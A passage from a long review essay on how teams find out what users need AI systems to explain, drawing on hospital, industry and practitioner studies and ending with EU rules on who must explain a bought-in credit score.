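| Product managers and user-experience staff | essential facts to disclose, such as how the company handles customer data | winning customers' support, satisfying ethics review boards |
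| Customer-centred staff | logs of inputs and outputs, measures of fairness | not stated |
| Legal teams | how a supplier collected its training data | checking licences and the labour rights of the people who labelled the data |
| End users | who made the model | judging whether the company is trustworthy |

The entry for legal teams comes from an illustration that Balayn and colleagues give, not from their interview results. The other rows are based on small numbers of people. The published percentages fit a group of 45 people but not one of 71. Several of them are 2%, but one person in 71 would round to 1% and two would round to 3%. The need to know who made the model came from 100% of end users but only 2% of participants overall, so that count apparently included only one end user. The table is a useful list of people to consult, but it can't show what most people in any of these roles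 want.

Many of these needs differ from Hanne's. A lawyer who asks where the training data came from wants to know about a supplier's conduct, so explaining a single output would not help. In the illustration, one organisation trains a model, a second builds an application on it and a third buys the application, so the second organisation's lawyers need records that only the first could have kept. Unless someone specifies that need before training begins, the records may not exist when the lawyers ask for them.

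Bringing these people together would not guarantee a good specification. Many participants did not say what they meant by "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" until the interviewers asked. Some organisations deploying AI systems admitted that they did not know what harm the systems could do, so they could not ask for the relevant information. Many items that earlier researchers considered important never came up in the interviews. Balayn and colleagues conclude that stakeholders' own views of their needs can't be the sole basis for deciding what companies must disclose. They also doubt that every need should be met, and leave open who should choose which needs to meet.

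### Whether a shared duty has an owner

The main objection to the shared view is that if everyone has a duty to find out what needs explaining, each party can assume that another has done it. Lawyers may assume that the product team has talked to users, while the product team may assume that the lawyers' list of mandatory explanations is complete.

The evidence for this objection is suggestive. The quality assessors whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed said that they needed to know about customers and end users to do their job, but could not get any information about them because of their position in the supply chain. At Graphmasters, support staff often disagreed about which team would know the answer to a user's question. These cases show how a need can go unaddressed when several teams are involved, but they don't show that sharing the specification caused the problem, because neither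 included a comparison with a single team doing everything.

Supporters can reply that people can share a task without leaving it unassigned, as long as each stage has a named owner. Explainability-by-Design has this built in, with a legal engineer for the analysis and a data engineer for the software. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar line. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* gives everyone involved in a decision some part in explaining it, but makes the product manager responsible for defining the explanation requirements. Senior management has overall responsibility, and both it and the compliance team should expect assurances from the product manager that the explanations are adequate. (How the law divides duties between a developer and a separate deployer is another matter.)

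Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI*, which came out of a project in the Dutch financial sector, is more detailed. For each question, it names one or more roles to make the choice and another to approve it and be accountable for it. The model developer finds out what explanations each group needs, and the model's owner approves the result. A business analyst then decides what information to give to whom, with the product owner's approval. Later, a model validator checks how satisfied people are with the explanations.

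The two schemes differ on who should define the requirements. The ICO gives the task to a product manager, while the Dutch checklist divides it between a model developer and a business analyst. That division creates a hand-over in which a question as ambiguous as Hanne's could lose its meaning. The checklist also puts its questions in an odd order. A team that followed it strictly would decide how explainable the model must be in the first stage of a project, before asking what people need explained in the next stage, when the team develops the model.

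Neither document reports a trial in which naming owners led to better explanations. Balasubramaniam and colleagues found that several organisations promised in their guidelines to name people responsible for their AI systems, whom others could contact about concerns. This suggests that companies find naming owners acceptable, but a person responsible for a system's operation isn't necessarily responsible for finding out what its users need explained.

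Naming owners is a sensible but partial answer to the objection. A manager can ask a named person whether the work is done, but naming an owner doesn't ensure that the owner consults the right people. The school pilot had someone in charge of every phase, yet the only reported feedback on its letters came from admissions staff. An authority that used the method could make one person responsible for testing the letters on parents, and could refuse to approve a letter until parents could say in their own words why their child had not got a place.

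## Can users say what they need before they have used the system?

An owner can consult the right people too early. The developers at St. Olavs learned almost nothing from interviewing clinicians who had not yet used the application. But at the German consultancy, interviews revealed more needs per person and per hour than focus groups or a survey. Sporsem and colleagues write that the two findings are in "clear tension".

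Obaidi and colleagues compared interviews only with other ways of asking people, not with observation, so the tension is smaller than it looks. Interviews could be the best way of asking and still reveal less than observation. That doesn't explain why the clinicians had so little to say when the office staff averaged more than ten needs each, but the two groups differed in at least four ways that might.

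| | Consultancy | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | a conventional personnel program | an AI model that scores videos |
| Experience of the product | staff already used it, and had three more minutes with it before the questions | none |
| What counted as success | many distinct needs | an explanation that would make clinicians trust the score |
| What people had to put into words | what puzzled them in the program | in part, how they judge an infant's movements |

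Since all four differences occurred together, neither study can show which one mattered. Other studies separate some of them.

### Unfamiliar software and unused software

Sporsem and colleagues attribute the failed interviews mainly to the clinicians' unfamiliarity with AI. The clinicians were also busy and saw the exercise as an interruption.

Users who have never worked with AI decision-support tools can sometimes still say what they need from explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. Ten of the 14 asked for information they could act on, such as trends in a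 patient's vital signs. Seven wanted short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain or biased a prediction might be.

These clinicians had more to base their answers on than the Norwegian ones. After some general questions, the interviewers showed them a desktop prototype with real patient data, predictions and computed reasons. The published results combine what people said before and after seeing it, so some of the wishes may be reactions to the prototype. Many of the clinicians also knew simpler scoring systems, so an AI alert was a new version of something familiar.

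Thinking about a particular patient can help clinicians say more specifically what they need. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale, but that is too general to give a developer much to build from. One clinician, considering an antidepressant for a patient called Janet, came close to stating a requirement. The clinician wanted the tool to compare the risk of bleeding if Janet took sertraline with aspirin and the risk of harm to her heart from weight gain or higher blood pressure.

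Experience with similar products also helps users say what they need. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, interviewed ten technicians who assign a stage of sleep to every 30 seconds of a night's brain-wave recording. Eight had experience with automatic scoring programs, but they deleted the programs' results and did the work themselves. When the researchers asked about an AI tool that did not exist yet, eight of the ten wanted explanations based on the wave patterns they had learned to look for, so that they could check its reasoning.

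The researchers knew why the technicians wanted explanations but not what the explanations should contain, so they watched one technician score recordings while thinking aloud, in weekly sessions over a month. They then spent two months trying out versions with the same technician and found two problems that the interviews had not revealed. The technician had no use for plots of the neural network's raw activity, and rejected a menu for choosing which patterns to display because scoring 30 seconds of recording usually takes only five to ten seconds.

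The use-case study by Burgath and colleagues suggests more directly that people don't have to use a product before they can say what needs explaining. The grid operator's staff named less than half as many needs for Microsoft Teams, which they knew well, as for the newly introduced Envilio. Regular use probably settles many questions, so it can remove needs as well as reveal them. Questions about specialist terms fit this pattern, with 18 for Envilio and five for Teams.

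But the study differed from the hospital's situation. Both products already existed, which Burgath and colleagues acknowledge may have helped participants imagine the steps. They also did not compare employees who had tried Envilio with those who had not. Neither product involved experts accepting a prediction about something they normally judge themselves. A use case for the hospital tool would have included a step such as "the application displays the risk of cerebral palsy". Nobody knows whether reading that would have prompted Hanne to ask what data the model had used.

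### Questions that come from surprise

Even using the system did not always prompt questions. Hanne asked her question only when a score seemed to imply more certainty than she had. With the third infant, she wondered why the model gave a risk of 8% when she and her colleagues saw no signs of the disorder. For the next four infants, the clinicians consulted the timeline in much the same way. When the model then gave a score of 76%, Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?"

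In *Questioning the AI*, practitioners reported that users naturally ask "why" after something surprising or abnormal. The need for such an explanation depends on a particular output, so users may be unable to state it in advance, however well they know the software. A trial in which the system only confirms what users think may therefore reveal very little.

A team might be able to look for surprises instead of waiting for them. The hospital had hundreds of old videos, so the developers could have looked for some on which the model and the clinicians disagreed, then shown those scores in an interview. Sporsem and colleagues don't report that the team tried this. The team did consider laboratory tests of several candidate explanations, but ruled them out as too expensive.

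### Many needs or the one that matters

The two studies also measured success differently. Before the consultancy's interviewees saw the list of types, 41 of their 96 distinct needs concerned domain knowledge, such as unclear terms. A sentence or two could meet many of these. The team at St. Olavs hospital was looking for an explanation without which it feared clinicians would reject the model. An interview that produced ten questions about vocabulary would have disappointed that team, though the consultancy would have counted it a success. Both findings can therefore be right, since interviews may work well for collecting many needs but poorly for discovering the one on which acceptance depends.

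Asking users which explanation they prefer only partly solves this problem. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same risk prediction, from a prototype that was not yet in use. SHAP showed how much each laboratory value had contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual gave the changes in those values that would have altered the prediction, and Anchors gave a simple rule that was enough to produce it. Most participants preferred SHAP for its clear graphics. They valued the counterfactuals for suggesting actions and found Anchors superficial.

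The participants could give reasons for their preferences without having used the system, but they were choosing among methods the researchers had selected. If the hospital team had offered its clinicians the same choice, the clinicians might well have picked SHAP, and the team might never have thought of a timeline.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Sporsem and colleagues also explain the failed interviews by tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people can use but not fully express. The developers saw an example when three clinicians disagreed about an infant. One of them replayed about ten seconds of the video in which she had noticed signs of cerebral palsy, pointed at the screen and made a questioning sound, "huuum?" After the third replay, her colleagues said that they saw it too, although nobody had put into words what they were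 seeing.

The developers got the idea for the timeline from this scene. They could hardly have got it from an interview, because the clinicians agreed by looking at the same moment rather than describing it.

The sleep technicians' manual names the patterns that matter and gives rules for them. For instance, slow delta waves in more than 20% of a 30-second stretch indicate the deepest stage of sleep. The technicians could therefore say what an explanation should refer to. Hanne also had a formal method for rating infants' movements, which she applied after seeing the score of 76%, so the difference is one of degree, but it helps to explain why one group of medical experts could describe a useful explanation in advance and another could not.

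Alternatively, the developers may have asked the wrong questions. Most were data scientists with little training in interviewing. One developer, Ingrid, later recalled asking clinicians, "What are you looking for?" If the clinicians thought she meant what they look for in infants, they had to describe a skill that they find hard to put into words. A more experienced interviewer might have asked about the last time colleagues disagreed and how they settled it, and might have heard about the replays.

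The account of these interviews seems to come mostly from the developers' recollections, and it omits the number of clinicians they asked. It is good evidence that this team's interviews failed, but weaker evidence that no interview could have worked.

### How asking distorts the answer

Users who do answer may be wrong about what they will need, because people tend to misjudge situations they have only imagined. Droste and colleagues expect this hypothetical bias to be a problem early in development, when people have to imagine a situation they have never experienced. Their survey of everyday software reduced the problem by asking people about programs they had recently used.

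Developers could make the task easier by suggesting an explanation and asking whether users would like it, but this invites what researchers call the why-not mentality. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes how people tend to accept an explanation because the offer seems to have no downside, without thinking of the cluttered screen or the time spent reading. In their 2026 guideline, Obaidi and colleagues still treat these two biases as a recurring difficulty.

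Open questions don't suggest an answer, but they leave people to imagine what they might need. Concrete suggestions make this easier, but people agree to them too readily. The consultancy's list of types is somewhere in between, and it may have encouraged interviewees to name needs they would never have had.

Neither bias fully explains what happened at the hospital. The why-not mentality would have produced too many requests, and hypothetical bias would have produced mistaken ones, but the clinicians gave hardly any useful answers. The biases are more of a concern in studies where users readily say they want explanations. Most of the sleep technicians, for example, asked for explanations, but the measured benefit was mixed. When nine technicians tested the finished tool, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised their average accuracy score from 60.2 to 61.3 across all the recordings,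 a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was clearer for isolated 30-second stretches, where the score rose from 46.6 to 50.3.

Asking people to picture their working day can make their answers more realistic. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, cardiologists praised a system for monitoring patients after treatment for an irregular heartbeat. When the researchers asked them to imagine using it in their daily routine, they raised concerns and expressed some expectations that may have been false. The system had been through two rounds of design by then, so seeing a prototype had not been enough to reveal these problems.

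A stricter test requires people to make some effort to read the explanations they say they want. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes an experiment in which a program offered explanations at every point, and the researchers recorded which ones participants requested. Because reading took time, participants had a reason to ignore explanations they didn't need. But someone has to write every explanation in advance, which is impractical for a large system. The method also can't reveal a need for an explanation that nobody has thought of.

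### Detecting needs from bodily signals

Some researchers have tried to avoid these biases by not asking users at all. In *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, Deters, Droste and Schneider (2024) had nine people work in Microsoft Excel while wearing a watch that measured signs of stress. The difficult parts included rotating text by 45 degrees without being told how, making a chart that came out looking different from the one in the instructions, and creating a "pivot table" without an explanation of the term. The researchers judged from screen recordings who had needed an explanation, then checked whether the watch had registered signs of stress at that moment.

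| Difficulty | People who needed an explanation | Detected from skin conductance | Detected from blood volume pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating text | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unexpected chart | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Unexplained term | 0 | none to detect | none to detect |

Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, missed seven of the 12 needs for an explanation. Four of the nine participants showed no peaks. When it did peak, the person needed an explanation in 68% of cases. Blood volume pulse, which tracks changes in the amount of blood near the skin, missed five needs, but 73% of its 112 alarms were false. Heart rate and skin temperature did not help identify needs.

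Deters and colleagues suggest combining data from many users, since a false alarm is unlikely if several people react at the same point. *Identifying Explanation Needs*, a paper from the same research group, describes such data as still too unreliable to detect needs while people use a program.

Even the figures in the table are uncertain, because the recordings may have missed some needs. Some of the watch's "false" alarms may therefore have been correct. Nobody appeared to need an explanation of a pivot table, which is odd because the researchers had chosen the term as one participants were unlikely to know. Someone who doesn't understand a word may show no sign of it on the screen. In the later survey of 66 people for *Identifying Explanation Needs*, participants described a recognisable pattern of behaviour for fewer than 30% of their needs about domain knowledge.

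Users would still have to wear a better sensor while using a working program or prototype, so it could not replace interviews held before either exists. It would also show only when a person was troubled, not why. A watch might have registered Hanne's unease at the score of 1%, but the team needed her question to know what to build.

### Asking the same people again

The most direct way to find out whether users can predict which explanations they will need is to ask them before and after they use a system. Few studies come close to this. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians rated how comfortable they would be using machine learning to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed). On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating fell from 4.30 before they tried such a tool to 3.50 afterwards. Comfort isn't an explanation need, but the drop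 shows that opinions given in advance can change within one study.

In an older study with a more suitable design, *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. They wanted to learn what information medical experts look for when they first encounter a diagnostic assistant. The laboratory study covered only that first encounter, so it could not track how needs change over months of routine work.

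Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for establishing trust in a tool, and matter less as users become familiar with it. This is plausible, but they interviewed each clinician only once, about a prototype. Eleven of the 14 said that trust depends on factors such as repeated use and consistent performance, which is a prediction about themselves and so open to hypothetical bias. Only two linked the need for explanations to a clinician's level of experience, and this mainly refers to experience of medicine rather than of the tool.

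Comparing different people has a similar weakness. For *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025) studied 40 German dairy farmers and sorted them into five groups by what they wanted explained. They linked the amount of detail farmers wanted to their experience with technology, but their comparison can't show whether a farmer who gained experience would want something different.

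*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) gives several reasons to follow the same users for longer. Excitement can distort their first impressions, they learn only gradually how a system works, and they start using it for tasks its makers did not intend. An interview straight after first use could therefore be almost as misleading as one held beforehand.

### A comparison that could settle the question

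A decisive study would ask the same users what they need explained before and after they use the system, and compare the needs they name. Before anyone uses the system, an interviewer would give them a written description and some concrete cases, and record who wants what explained and in which situation. The users would then work with a functioning version, including on cases where its output conflicts with their own judgement. An observer would note their questions, and the interviewer would interview them again after a week and after several months. People who did not know when each need had come up would decide which ones matched.

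The results should include both the share of needs arising in use that people had predicted and the share of predicted needs that arose. A usability study by Hornbæk and colleagues, summarised by Burgath and colleagues, shows why both matter. Usability experts looked for likely problems in written use cases, and the researchers compared the results with a test in which people thought aloud while using the system. Of all the types of problem found, 24% appeared in both the reading and the test, 34% only in the test, and 42% only in the reading. The experts had predicted 24 / (24 + 34), about 41%, of the types that came up in the test. Only 24 / (24 + 42), about 36%, of the types they predicted came up there. The rest of their predictions may have been false alarms or real problems that the test missed. These were experts looking for usability problems, so the figures for users predicting their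 own explanation needs could be quite different.

The study would need two comparison groups. One would have the same interviews without using the system in between, because people may think of more needs just from being asked again. The other would be interviewed only after use, in case people learn from the first interview what to look for. Repeating the study with a conventional program and an AI model would help to separate the effect of unfamiliar technology from the effect of not having used the system. The researchers would also have to record which explanations people used and whether their decisions improved, so that many small questions about terms did not outweigh one important question about a risk score.

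Burgath and colleagues plan a follow-up that would do part of this in a real development project. If users predict most of the needs that matter, an analyst could do much of the elicitation before anyone builds the system. If they predict few, there is a stronger case for giving the work to whoever is present during use.

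## Are development teams able to find out what users need?

Developers are usually the ones present when users try out a new system, so they often get the job of finding out what needs explaining. Their presence helps only if they know how to question and observe users and their employer gives them the time and a reason to do it.

### Who gets the job

Around 2019, few firms seem to have given anyone the job of finding out which explanations users need. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. They found that explanations of individual predictions mostly went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check a model before releasing it. Of the eight uses the paper details, five served these engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.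 In all eight cases, the organisation judged explanations by a mathematical property, such as whether the credit assigned to the inputs added up correctly, and not by whether users such as loan officers understood them.

Organisations had reasons to keep explanations in-house. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, some risked exposing private data, and many contradicted what experts in the field believed. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no method for deciding why they wanted an explanation, which would have been the first step in elicitation. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists, who saw explanations as a way to build trust within their own organisations.

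Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when*, interviewed 30 employees of a large technology company in 2019 about systems that process text. Developers there had to explain their models to clients' experts, and some tried to guess what users would ask. One researcher who had helped build a tool for writing job descriptions expected people to ask how it had produced the descriptions.

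Teams sometimes guessed wrong at first about which explanation their users wanted. A product manager recalled that business users found a chart based on LIME confusing and asked for a short text instead. Another project began by showing experts diagrams and equations, and took a few weeks to switch to examples. Both teams learned what their users wanted only after showing them something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed no clients, so their study cannot show how many wrong guesses went unnoticed.

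*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and explainability. In studies from before 2022, staff mostly improvised explanations without guidance or support. Studies since 2023 describe formal goals and procedures. In healthcare and finance, firms now more often assign practitioners to design explanations with experts in those fields. User-experience (UX) staff, who study and design how people interact with a product, often coordinate this work with programme managers.

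Deng and colleagues found that development teams' contact with users is still largely indirect and usually comes after the core features are finished. By then, a team can still add a sentence to a screen, but it may be too late to change what the model computes.

Most of this evidence is practitioners' accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. If clinicians can't fully describe how they judge an infant, developers may not describe their own habits accurately either.

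### What practitioners think they have to explain

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability*, asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, to define explainability. Eight of the practitioners worked as data scientists, and none had a job title in user research or requirements engineering.

Definitions of explainability varied with people's jobs. An architect of face-recognition systems wanted engineers to understand how a model works internally. A data scientist in real estate wanted to tell non-technical people what kinds of data a system used. Others saw explainability as a way to win trust, find faults or prevent bias. These are all reasonable aims, but colleagues with different aims could agree to make a system explainable and then expect different features.

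Seven of the 14 had end users in mind, and five of those seven had no standard practice for explaining anything to them. One of the five still worked closely with clients to clarify what they expected.

Habiba and colleagues also asked practitioners what made explaining difficult. Ten named communicating with non-technical people, seven named the lack of standard approaches, and six named their own difficulty understanding the model. Only three mentioned limited resources.

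The most common answer suggests that many of these practitioners saw their task as putting technical knowledge into simple words. Hanne's question at the hospital didn't call for that, because the timeline that satisfied her taught her nothing about algorithms. A developer who sees the task this way may never ask whether users want the technical knowledge at all. Some practitioners did think about the users. One said that "you need to understand users, their domain knowledge, their background", and another found it hard to determine who the explanations were for.

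### How vagueness spread at Daimler Truck

Habiba also led *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (July 2026), a study that gave practitioners requirements work to do instead of asking them about it. Eight people at Daimler Truck worked on Active Side Guard Assist, a real feature that detects cyclists and pedestrians beside a turning lorry. They had to find out what the feature should explain, write the requirements, and check the result. They thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could hear where they got stuck.

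| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | people understood "explanation" differently and had no shared terms |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | the discussion drifted to familiar topics, and a few people dominated it |
| Elicitation | Task analysis (breaking work into steps) | participants could not tell where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Specification | Sentences with a fixed structure | requirements overlapped, varied in detail and were hard to test |
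| Specification | Use case diagrams | the diagrams left out explanations that concern many functions at once |
| Specification | Softgoal graphs (maps of how goals help or harm each other) | the graphs became too complex to manage |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | the requirements contained nothing measurable |
| Validation | Walkthroughs | the requirements were too incomplete to assess |
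| Validation | Compliance check | legal terms were unclear, and openness conflicted with confidentiality |

The participants began in three groups, each using its own elicitation technique. Together with the researchers, they merged the results into one document, then formed new groups to write the specifications. They had never agreed on what counted as an explanation, so they did not know how to make the requirements measurable. In the validation step, they often discussed how clearly a requirement was worded instead of whether the explanation would help anyone.

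For example, the hypothetical requirement "The system must explain its warnings" could mean showing the driver what the sensors have detected during a turn, or telling a mechanic afterwards why the warning sounded. Careful editing can't settle which one the company needs, but a single conversation with a driver might. Until somebody decides, a tester can't check the requirement.

However, the participants were six engineers and two researchers, with no drivers, so they relied on their own ideas of what drivers want explained. They also had no legal expert, although European and UN rules require the feature, and they struggled with the legal terms when they checked compliance.

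The study therefore can't show whether the participants lacked skill or access to users. All eight were familiar with requirements work, which suggests that general experience of it is not enough. The researchers could repeat the exercise with drivers in some of the groups. They currently plan to develop a new framework from these early results and evaluate it with the same practitioners, which would leave the question open unless they also include drivers.

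### A tool that helps with the wording

Some of the trouble at Daimler Truck was with writing requirements, and Obaidi and colleagues built a web tool that helps with this. The user enters an explanation need, and a language model (GPT-4o-mini) drafts a requirement. The tool then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each of their ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement and suggests improvements.

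Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand, using the guideline, and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Since everyone worked by hand first, practice may explain some of the reduction.

Eighteen software developers then rated the requirements from −3 to +3 and gave similar ratings to those written by hand and those written with the tool. The median rating for how well the wording would help them build the feature was 1.5 for requirements written by hand and 2 for those written with the tool. The median for how well the requirement was formulated was 1 for both. Neither comparison was statistically significant, but with so few raters the study could easily have missed a small difference.

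A saving of 26 seconds per requirement adds up to about 43 minutes for 100 requirements, which is minor compared with the work of finding out what users need. For the hospital team, the hard part was discovering that it needed a requirement about moments in a video.

The tool also can't check whether someone has entered the right need, or a need for explanation at all. In one case, the requirement written with its help was for "error-free quantity information for juices in the shopping list", which would be a repair rather than an explanation. At Daimler Truck, the tool might have made the requirements easier to test, but they would still have been based on what engineers assumed drivers wanted.

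### What developers design when they have no users to ask

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied developers' explanations on a much larger scale. They asked 194 graduate students to explain a hypothetical device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The students had to write a general guide to the device and an explanation of one patient's result. In the second of two experiments, the researchers specified that nurses or volunteers would read the guide and patients would read the explanation.

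The participants came from a course in which 63% of students had experience in data science and 51% in software engineering, from internships, research or jobs. They had also attended lectures on explanation methods, which briefly covered how readers' needs differ. The task took about eight hours.

The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would make sense only to someone with machine learning expertise. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of a single result marked areas on the image of the eye, often without saying how to read them. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. A much better explanation told the patient in a few sentences what the scan showed, that the condition could lead to blindness, and that they should urgently see an eye specialist.

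Every participant received a written policy on explanations, but it hardly helped. In the first experiment, with 124 participants, varying the policy's length and stated purpose made little difference. In the second, the researchers graded the other 70 on whether they had followed the policy. These participants met more of its requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, and paid more attention to how people would use the device, but most of their explanations still required technical expertise.

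The experiments tested whether developers can design explanations, not whether they can find out what to explain, since the participants had no nurses or patients to consult. The researchers, rather than patients or nurses, judged the results, after interviewing patients and medical professionals about screening devices. The findings are still good evidence that developers default to the methods they know. The hospital's developers similarly began by assuming that clinicians wanted the explanations they themselves would have wanted. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls the resulting gap between toolmakers and users "expert-centric bias".

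### Training, and what specialists can add

Data scientists have had little occasion to learn how to interview and observe people. Sporsem and colleagues cite criticism that data science has no systematic methods for qualitative research, which studies in detail what people say and do instead of measuring it. This mattered less a few years ago, when data scientists seldom dealt with end users. Software engineering has such methods. Its researchers have known for more than 30 years that users often can't state their needs, and they recommend watching people at work. Sporsem and colleagues believe that data scientists can adopt these practices, as the hospital team did.

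But the hospital team had a researcher's help, which most teams lack. The paper credits the team with the three days of observation that led to the timeline. It also says that only the researcher, Sporsem, did the study's fieldwork in the clinic, because a children's clinic is a delicate setting. So it is unclear how much the developers saw for themselves. If they relied on Sporsem's observations, the case is weaker evidence that data scientists can do this work alone.

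A firm could instead add specialists in explainable AI (XAI) to the team. They know what information they can get from a model, and they can prevent some misuse of explanation tools. Deng and colleagues describe data scientists who trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. But XAI specialists don't necessarily know what users need. The hospital team had two, and one was surprised that the clinicians didn't demand detailed explanations.

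User researchers are better prepared to find out what people need, but they may not know what a model can provide. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a designer who was working on the screen for a tool that classifies items in documents. She said of the model, "I don't know how that works," and was unsure what to put on the screen. Deng and colleagues report that UX researchers find generative AI even more opaque than earlier models.

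A user researcher who heard Hanne's question might not have known that a timeline was possible, and a data scientist might have replied with a Grad-CAM image. It would make sense for both to hear such a question and discuss it with the user. This is an inference from the weaknesses of each, however, since none of these studies compared teams with and without a user researcher.

### Time and incentives

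Even a skilled team needs time, staff and money to find out what users need. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and safety as well as explainability, so the figure isn't specific to explanations. Design and user-facing staff are in particularly short supply, and their jobs are often insecure. Start-ups have more difficulty than large companies. Participants in two of the studies said they had tried to involve experts in evaluating a model but failed because the schedules did not match and the budget was too small.

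A company is more likely to pay for this work if it expects something in return. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however good its explanations were. Cost and speed determined what was practical. Whether people trusted and used a system partly depended on how easily they could understand it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to find out what financial staff need explained, but only once a system is accurate and lawful, and only within budget.

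Two recent studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that explainability work gained support inside companies when customers showed that they wanted more transparent systems. Practitioners also win support by pointing to existing or expected regulation.

Other incentives discourage developers from asking users what they need. Nine of the 14 practitioners studied by Habiba and colleagues said that explanations can conflict with security or privacy. One described a system that detects car insurance fraud. If it explained in detail why it had flagged a claim, fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection. Some employees interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues worried about revealing too much about how their company's technology worked. Both concerns can be legitimate, but a team that doesn't want to explain something has little reason to find out whether users want it explained.

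Customer demand also does little for people who aren't customers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system can tell the vendor what its loan officers need explained, and can switch vendors if it is ignored. A rejected applicant has no contract with the vendor and may not know which company made the system. Unless the bank or the law requires it, the vendor's developers have little commercial reason to find out what that applicant needs explained.

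## Who must explain when developer and deployer are different organisations?

Suppose Marta asks a bank in the European Union for a loan of €12,000. The bank bought its credit-scoring model from a vendor and runs it on its own computers. The model gives Marta 540 points, and the bank refuses the loan because it lends only to people with at least 600. She asks why it refused her.

The bank can answer part of this because it has Marta's application and score, and it set the minimum score. But if the software returns only a number, the bank doesn't know which facts about her lowered it. The vendor knows how the model weighs its inputs, what data it was trained on and perhaps which borrowers it tends to misjudge, but has no information about Marta.

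The bank could test the model without the vendor's help by changing one fact and running it again. Marta is using 80% of her credit card limit. If the bank enters 30% instead and the score rises to 612, it can tell her that a lower card balance would have raised her score above the minimum. This works only if the software and licence allow such tests, and it misses any change that nobody thinks to try.

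Both firms could foresee without research that refused applicants would ask why, but it is harder to foresee what applicants want to do with the answer. If Marta suspects that the bank has her income wrong, she needs to see the data it used. She may want to know what to change before she applies again, or whether the model is unfair to people like her. The bank's branch staff are likely to hear such questions, but the vendor's developers decide which of them the software can answer.

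### What the bank owes the applicant now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. If a decision with serious effects is made solely by automated processing, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on two cases in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. One of its reasons was that the lender usually doesn't have the information the customer is entitled to.

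The second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Marta's bank could find this out by rerunning the model.

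The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

In both cases, the company that produced the score had also processed the customer's data. The vendor in Marta's case only sold software, so it is probably not a controller, and she has to turn to the bank. If the bank had sent her data to the vendor and bought a finished score, the vendor might have owed her the explanation. Who has to explain can therefore depend on which organisation ran the model. The procedure for trade secrets also works badly for a bank that runs bought-in software, because the bank can't give a court information it never received. The bank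 needs a contract that obliges the vendor to provide that information.

If a loan officer had genuinely reconsidered Marta's case, the decision might not count as solely automated, and she could lose this right under the GDPR. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit covers much of that gap because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and the lender must provide it no matter who developed the model. The directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

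### Reasons for refusal in the United States

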